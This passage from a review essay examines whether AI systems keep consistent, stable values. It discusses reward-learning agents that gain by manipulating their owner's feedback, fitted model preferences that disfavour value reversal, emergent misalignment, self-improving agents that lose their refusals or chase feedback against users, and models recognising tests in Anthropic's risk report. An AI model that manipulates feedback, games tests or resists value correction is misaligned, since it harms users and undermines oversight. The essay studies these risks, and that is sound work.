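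The reviewers found a gap in each suggested way of ending the regress. Learning what people really mean by their feedback only restates the problem if no feedback is fully reliable. A principle that applies at every level, such as preferring simple explanations, leaves open who or what will judge whether the system applies it well. A system that evaluates its own reasoning depends heavily on its starting point, and two such systems may reach different conclusions. The reviewers did not consider these gaps fatal, because Demski had listed open problems without claiming to solve them.

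A critic commenting on *Recursive Quantilizers II* doubted that designers need so many levels. The critic argued that people may be unable to give useful feedback on very abstract questions about learning, and that a good enough idea of helpfulness might work even for systems well beyond human ability. Demski replied that the system could extend people's feedback to levels they never reach, and that any fixed way of interpreting feedback would probably break down in a powerful enough system. The critic agreed about extremely powerful systems but expected people to notice a failing method and replace it in time. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether people would notice the failure before it did serious harm.

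### Where the standard of good reasoning comes from

A system that revises its standard of good reasoning has to start with one. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, argue that the standard in AI rests on a description of how people do reason rather than a theory of how they should. People work more easily with machines they can understand, and unpredictable behaviour frightens them. A perfectly rational machine would almost certainly fail Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. It might also seem eerie, like a robot that looks almost human, though Besold and Uckelman admit the evidence for this effect is inconsistent.

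When asked about the witness who saw a blue cab, a machine built to pass for human should give the common answer of 0.8, but a court would be better served by 0.41. Besold and Uckelman make an exception for pocket calculators, whose users care only about getting the right result, and for projects that aim at mathematically ideal agents. These exceptions cover many machines, including Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, whose users don't care whether it thinks like a postal worker. The argument is much stronger for machines that people talk to than for machines they use to get answers.

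Demski treats human practice as evidence of what is correct but doesn't think it defines what is correct, because people can recognise many of their own mistakes.

### Learning ethics from experience

Children seem to acquire ethical standards in a similar way, according to Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). They start by trusting their own senses and the people around them. Without this initial trust, they could never gather evidence that anyone was reliable. The trust is provisional, and children become more selective as some of their expectations fail. By the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures question rules from adults in authority on the grounds that the rules seem harmful or unfair. So they don't simply copy the values of the adults around them.

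Railton also polls his students about runaway trolleys. About 80% say one should divert a trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. About 75% say one should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Physical force doesn't explain the difference, since 60% to 70% also say one should not beckon a man onto the track from a distance. Most students would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for diverting the trolley. Railton suggests that they judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, drawing on what they have learned about people. He regards these informal polls as only suggestive.

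In another of his polls, the share of students who approved of programming a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger for five pedestrians rose from 35% to 65% over several years. Opinions also shifted within a single term as the class discussed the question, while answers to the trolley cases hardly changed. This is some evidence that experience and discussion change certain ethical judgements but not others, though it doesn't show that the later judgements are better.

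Railton proposes that machines, too, should begin with curiosity and provisional trust, learn ethics by working with people, and be able to question a harmful instruction, though he says he has no expertise in building them. But by his own account, children learning about social life also come to favour people they see as members of their own group. A machine that learned from bad company might pick up worse habits, and it would lack whatever evolution has given children for living with others unless its designers supplied a substitute.

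### What keeps revision on course

An agent that can revise its standards can give up good ones as well as bad ones. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to pursue while already pursuing it. Such an agent may have a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose a household robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the kitchen cleaned or the roof repaired. It could score 10 by cleaning but only 4 by repairing. If its goal is whatever she answers when it asks, it gains by mentioning the dirty kitchen first. Its designers could specify that only her uninfluenced wishes count, but they would have to define influence, and the robot would act on any mistake in the definition.

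Fixing the rule of revision therefore moves the problem from the goal to the rule, as in Goertzel's proposal, where the final goals depend entirely on the rule for changing them. This can still be progress if the rule can correct a poor initial standard. Suppose each revision turns an error of e into e²/10. An error of 5 shrinks to 2.5, then to about 0.6 and 0.04. An error of 12 grows to 14.4, then to about 21 and 43. A designer with this rule needs only an initial standard with an error below 10.

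Demski hopes there is such a region, which he calls a basin of attraction, where a roughly right system will correct its remaining faults. But he expects many other equally consistent value systems to have their own basins. Nobody knows where the boundaries are, and a system in the wrong basin would regard each step away from its designers' standards as an improvement.

His critic would instead leave more of the revising to people. The system would fall back on a safe routine in any situation outside an approved list, and people would lengthen the list as they gained confidence. If the list was too short, the system would fail to complete a task, and its designers could see the failure and correct it. The system would be less useful in the meantime, and it would still have to recognise when a situation was not on the list.

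## Whether AI systems grow more consistent and keep their trained values

Plans to protect an agent's standards, or to keep them open to revision, assume that the agent has fairly definite standards. Only experiments can show whether a language model does, because nobody writes its goals down as code. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

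Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected capable systems to become consistent because inconsistent ones can be exploited. The evidence from experiments on language models is mixed. Larger models rank possible states of the world more consistently than smaller ones do, but when models work for a long time on a hard problem, their mistakes tend to differ from one attempt to the next.

### One set of utilities for 500 outcomes

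Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one. Because 500 descriptions form 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them, using a method designed to find the most informative pair to ask about next.

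They then searched for utilities that would explain the answers. A model sometimes answers the same question differently, so they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², as if the model drew the utility afresh from a bell curve each time. The probability that the model chooses X over Y is then

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ of X − μ of Y) / √(σ² of X + σ² of Y)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose X over Y 84% of the time, Y over Z 84% of the time, and X over Z 98% of the time. If it made the first two choices but usually preferred Z to X, no utilities would fit its answers well.

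The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The researchers also sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles like the car buyer's. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%.

Bales's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function does not undermine this result, because each outcome had to keep the same utility in every comparison. The researchers also tested both how well the utilities could be fitted to choices and how well they predicted them.

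As the models grew, they also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires. The gap between the utility a model gave to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, and the gamble's expected utility shrank. It also shrank for gambles whose probabilities the models had to supply themselves, as when they compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates. Across models, the correlation between this second gap and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about −0.68.

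Another test examined whether models value some things as means to others. In each of 20 invented situations, one starting point was more likely than the other to lead to a good end, for example 70% likely rather than 20%. Larger models valued the starting points more closely in line with where they were likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that it depended on what the models had learned about how such situations turn out.

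### What a forced choice can hide

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express a gap in its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues took the fact that larger models answer more decisively as a sign that their preferences are more complete, though they noted that decisive answers could still be arranged at random. The woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would also have to pick a letter, and if she picked each one half the time, she would look indifferent. To distinguish a preference gap from indifference, an experimenter would need Thornley's test, which checks whether adding a dollar to one option settles the choice.

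Pooling the results from both orders of the options can hide another kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks whichever option comes first reverses its choice when the options are swapped, but in the pooled data it chooses each outcome half the time and so appears indifferent between them.

One of the study's results fits poorly with ideal rationality. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or another sum after 1 to 60 months. Their main analysis excluded models whose answers showed no consistent pattern. As models grew, a hyperbolic curve fit their answers better and an exponential curve fit worse. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can change its preference between an earlier and a later payment merely because both are getting closer, whereas one that discounts exponentially doesn't, because it discounts by the same proportion for every month of delay.

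Suppose an agent values a delayed sum of money by dividing it by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, since 1,150/1.2 is about $958. Two years ahead, it prefers the $1,150, because it values that at about $319 and the $1,000 at about $294. If it always counts the delay from the present, it will plan to wait and then change its mind without learning anything new. No such reversal appeared in the experiment, because every choice included money now. People who discount hyperbolically reverse themselves in this way, and an agent could too, even if its answers to other questions fit one utility function well.

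Nearly all these results come from one-letter answers to questions about imaginary situations. In one test, the models answered freely, for example by naming the painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many options, but the utilities still fail to predict almost 40% of the answers. A model's stated values may also differ from its fitted ranking. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet Mazeika and colleagues report that it may deny favouring any country if asked directly.

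### How much of a model's error is random

Consistency looks different when a task has a right answer and takes many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They used the division of error into bias and variance, with no term for noise. In the debate over heuristics, variance came from the sample that a method happened to learn from. Here the model stays the same, and the variance comes from running it many times on one task. Their measure is

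random share of error = variance / (bias² + variance).

They call this error-incoherence, though it is unrelated to the axioms of probability or preference. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake on every run and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

The table works this out for a question with four possible answers, the first of which is right. It uses squared error, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried with similar results. A right answer has an error of 0. A wrong answer has an error of 2, because the model gives the right option 0 instead of 1 and a wrong option 1 instead of 0, and each of these adds 1.

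| The model's answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Random share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the second | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The first 80% of the time, the second 20% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| The first 99% of the time, the second 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on each question. Some questions came from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers also used SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software, and recorded which automatic checks the repaired program passed on each run.

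Random error made up a larger share of the total error on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers compared runs on the same question, some with longer reasoning than usual and some without. The longer runs were about as accurate, but a clearly larger share of their error was random. SWE-bench runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

This doesn't establish that long reasoning makes a model erratic. Unusually long reasoning may be partly a symptom of an erratic run, since a model may reason for longer once it has got into difficulty. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

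Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The random share of those errors also fell on easy questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. They infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

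They also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, other creatures and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. Like Thorstad's comparison of humans with rats, this is weak evidence, because people may notice more inconsistency in agents that do more things.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems' failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, agents that protect a mistaken goal for as long as they run, the most worrying kind in the theory of self-modification, would be less common than erratic ones.

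### A rare failure counts as a random one

Their measure does not fully support that conclusion. In the last row of the table, the model gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, yet 99% of its error counts as random because it errs so rarely. When only one wrong answer occurs, the random share is 1 minus the error rate. Suppose an agent does honest work on 99 runs and carries out a careful plan to steal money on the hundredth. Almost all its error would count as random, even though the theft was deliberate.

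The same arithmetic may explain part of the result for hard questions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a random share of 0. If a larger model gives the right answer half the time and that wrong answer the other half, its random share is 0.5. The larger model is less predictable only because it is more capable. Larger models improved fastest on the hardest questions, where the random share did not fall.

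Hägele and colleagues wanted tasks with clear targets, and they believe the models' training objectives matched those targets well, so a model had little opportunity to show that it had learned the wrong goal. They say that bias from a badly specified training objective could come to dominate as models improve. Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist, which kept riding in circles to collect a bonus, was a consistent failure of this kind. Hägele and colleagues therefore consider it more important, given their results, to find and correct badly specified objectives.

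When a task had no right answer, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. For open-ended safety questions, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much these lists differed. The replies varied more when the reasoning was longer, and when asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different reply on nearly every run. Some of that variation may be in what the replies mention rather than in what the model would do.

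### Steady rankings and unsteady work

The two studies can both be right because they treat randomness in opposite ways. Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers and ask whether the averages form a single ranking. They count a model that chooses X over Y 84% of the time as preferring X, and the variances of the fitted utilities account for its other answers. Hägele and colleagues measure this variation. If X were the right answer, the 16% of runs that ended in Y would be errors, and their method would count 84% of that error as random.

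Longer tasks make the difference greater. Suppose an agent has a perfectly consistent ranking and acts on it correctly 99% of the time. In a 100-step task where it can't repair a slip, it would finish without one only about 37% of the time. Its results could keep changing from run to run even if its ranking stayed the same. A test of finished work would then show mostly the slips, even though a test with one-letter answers would show the consistent ranking.

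Designers can make a system's output more consistent without making the model more consistent. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of up to 32 runs of o4-mini and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, variance accounts for 75% of the total error. Averaging ten runs reduces the variance to 0.03 and its share of the error to 23%. An agent can't average over ten attempts at an irreversible step, such as sending an email or deleting a file, but it can check its work before taking that step.

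A company that wants an agent to finish long tasks has a strong reason to add such checks, since an agent that keeps undoing its own work is of little use. The pressure towards consistency may therefore act more on the whole system, including its checks and its records of past actions, than on the model inside it. This pressure applies whether the system's goal is good or bad, since averaging removes random slips equally well in both cases.

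### When developers retrain a model

A model with a consistent ranking could have a different one after more training. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, and they want its other behaviour to stay the same.

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task may change its behavior more broadly. They fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A developer who expected the training to affect only the model's code would have changed its behavior in general.

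Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined why the damage is so broad and why it is greater on some questions than on others. They first varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow lesson without the general harm. They found no strong example of a model that had learned the lesson at least as well and behaved better elsewhere. A better method may exist, since they tested only some schedules, but the result suggests that the problem is more than an unlucky choice of settings.

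A return to the model's pretrained state doesn't seem to fully explain the damage from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning simply undid the later stages of training, the fine-tuned model should score like the pretrained one on alignment tests, but the average and spread of their scores usually differ. Zhang and colleagues do see possible signs of a positive correlation, meaning that the two models tend to do badly on the same questions. The pretrained model may therefore influence where the damage appears, even if fine-tuning doesn't restore that model.

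Their other results also point to something present before the fine-tuning. The researchers could partly predict which questions the fine-tuned model would answer badly from the original models' activations, the internal numbers a network produces as it processes a question. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations in similar directions for the training examples and for the unrelated test questions. What the models learned about code and the change in their general conduct seem to share some internal mechanisms, so a developer can't assume that training will change one without changing the other.

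Values can also spread beyond the training examples when developers want them to. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles based on US census data, then trained a model to match the assembly's preferences. The model became less politically biased, including in situations outside the training examples. Developers can therefore move a model's expressed preferences in a chosen direction, but this doesn't show that the new preferences would survive the next round of training. If anything, the ease of changing them is a reason to doubt it.

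### When an agent learns from its own work

Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, but an agent that generates its own training material or keeps notes on its past work can lose its good behaviour without anyone intending harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this in agents that improve themselves by retraining their models, storing memories, making tools or reorganising how they work.

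In a self-training method called Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested models trained this way on several collections of harmful requests, and all of them had become less safe. They also repeated the training with two models of 7 billion parameters, measuring safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, and it trended clearly downward. Ordinary practice at a useful skill was enough to make the models less safe, even though nobody had included insecure code to teach them bad conduct.

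Shao and colleagues found something similar in an agent that operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks as it improves. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites. They describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. On that account, the agent lost the habits that had kept it from serving other people's harmful goals, rather than acquiring a harmful goal of its own.

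An agent's behavior can change without retraining. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, work through software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without access to these strategies.

| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
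| The request for harmful code succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Going by the two figures in the last column, the agent neither refused nor successfully fulfilled 25% of requests. The fall in refusals therefore measures how much its willingness changed, while the success rate measures how much harm resulted.

In this experiment, the model's parameters were the same in both columns, so if its developers deleted the notes, the agent should go back to refusing almost everything. The trained values were still there in some sense, but they no longer determined what the agent did. Self-training is harder to undo because the change is spread through the model's parameters. The developers would have to restore an earlier copy and lose what the agent had learned since.

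An agent can also learn the wrong measure of success from its memories. For example, a customer service agent that has noticed people leave good reviews after getting refunds may start to offer refunds nobody asked for. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases of this kind in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had brought good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent told a person who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled and GPT-5 the least.

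The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the 60% measures how readily the models follow a misleading record, not how often agents will acquire one. They also let an agent build up its own record over 100 rounds of simulated conversations and report similar results, on a smaller scale. The failure resembles the household robot's learning to ask its owner leading questions. In both cases, the agent mistakes a sign of success for success itself, and more experience makes the mistake worse.

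Agents that made their own tools created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. These failures of judgement needn't involve any change of values, but an agent that installs a malicious tool may end up serving the tool's author.

### When an agent could choose its own values

These agents' values changed as a side effect of learning, not because the agents decided to adopt new ones. Everitt and colleagues don't count such changes as self-modification, so the experiments don't test the prediction that an agent will protect its goal when it foresees a change to that goal and judges the change by its current goal. The experiments also don't test the worst case that Tětek and colleagues describe, in which an agent's own small errors of choice add up until it loses everything.

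Mazeika and colleagues came closer to testing the first prediction by asking models about futures in which their preferences had reversed. If a model gives one outcome a utility of 2 and another a utility of −1, a future in which it preferred the second would be a severe reversal, with a size of 3. If the two utilities were 0.5 and 0.4, the reversal would be slight, with a size of 0.1. The researchers added descriptions of such futures to the list of outcomes, refitted the utilities, and checked whether the models ranked severe reversals lower than slight ones. Larger models had a stronger tendency to do so.

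Omohundro and Bostrom would expect that result. But the models only chose between descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models resist changes to their values. A model may also act during training to protect the values it already has.

Even a model that would rather keep its values can lose them. The computer-using agent never had a chance to weigh its refusals against the skill it was learning, because nothing in its training presented the loss as a choice. An agent could protect its values from this kind of change only if it could predict the side effects of its own learning. Zhang and colleagues only partly succeeded at predicting such effects, even with full access to a model's activations, which suggests that this would be difficult.

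### Why the risk is low for now

Developers must decide whether a model is safe to use before researchers have settled these questions. In August, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out the case for its own systems in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report covers February to July and raises the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

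The case includes three claims. First, the models are unlikely to have kept strong abilities hidden. Second, severe misalignment affecting their conduct in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Third, misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, but the expected harm from it is low and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The claim about unnoticed misalignment relies on four arguments, each weaker than the conclusion. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and an examination of how Anthropic really trained the models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can together make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose each would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. All four would miss it less than 1% of the time if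 their failures were unrelated (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008), but 30% of the time if they all failed for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine more than one of these arguments, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.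 Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part or blocked publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publishing.

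Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. If a model's values had been shown to be good and lasting, greater ability would be less of a worry, because the model would use it for the same ends. But a judgement that relies on the model's limited ability stops holding as that ability grows. Developers have to make it again for each stronger model, and may also have to do so for the same model after it has learned from its own work.
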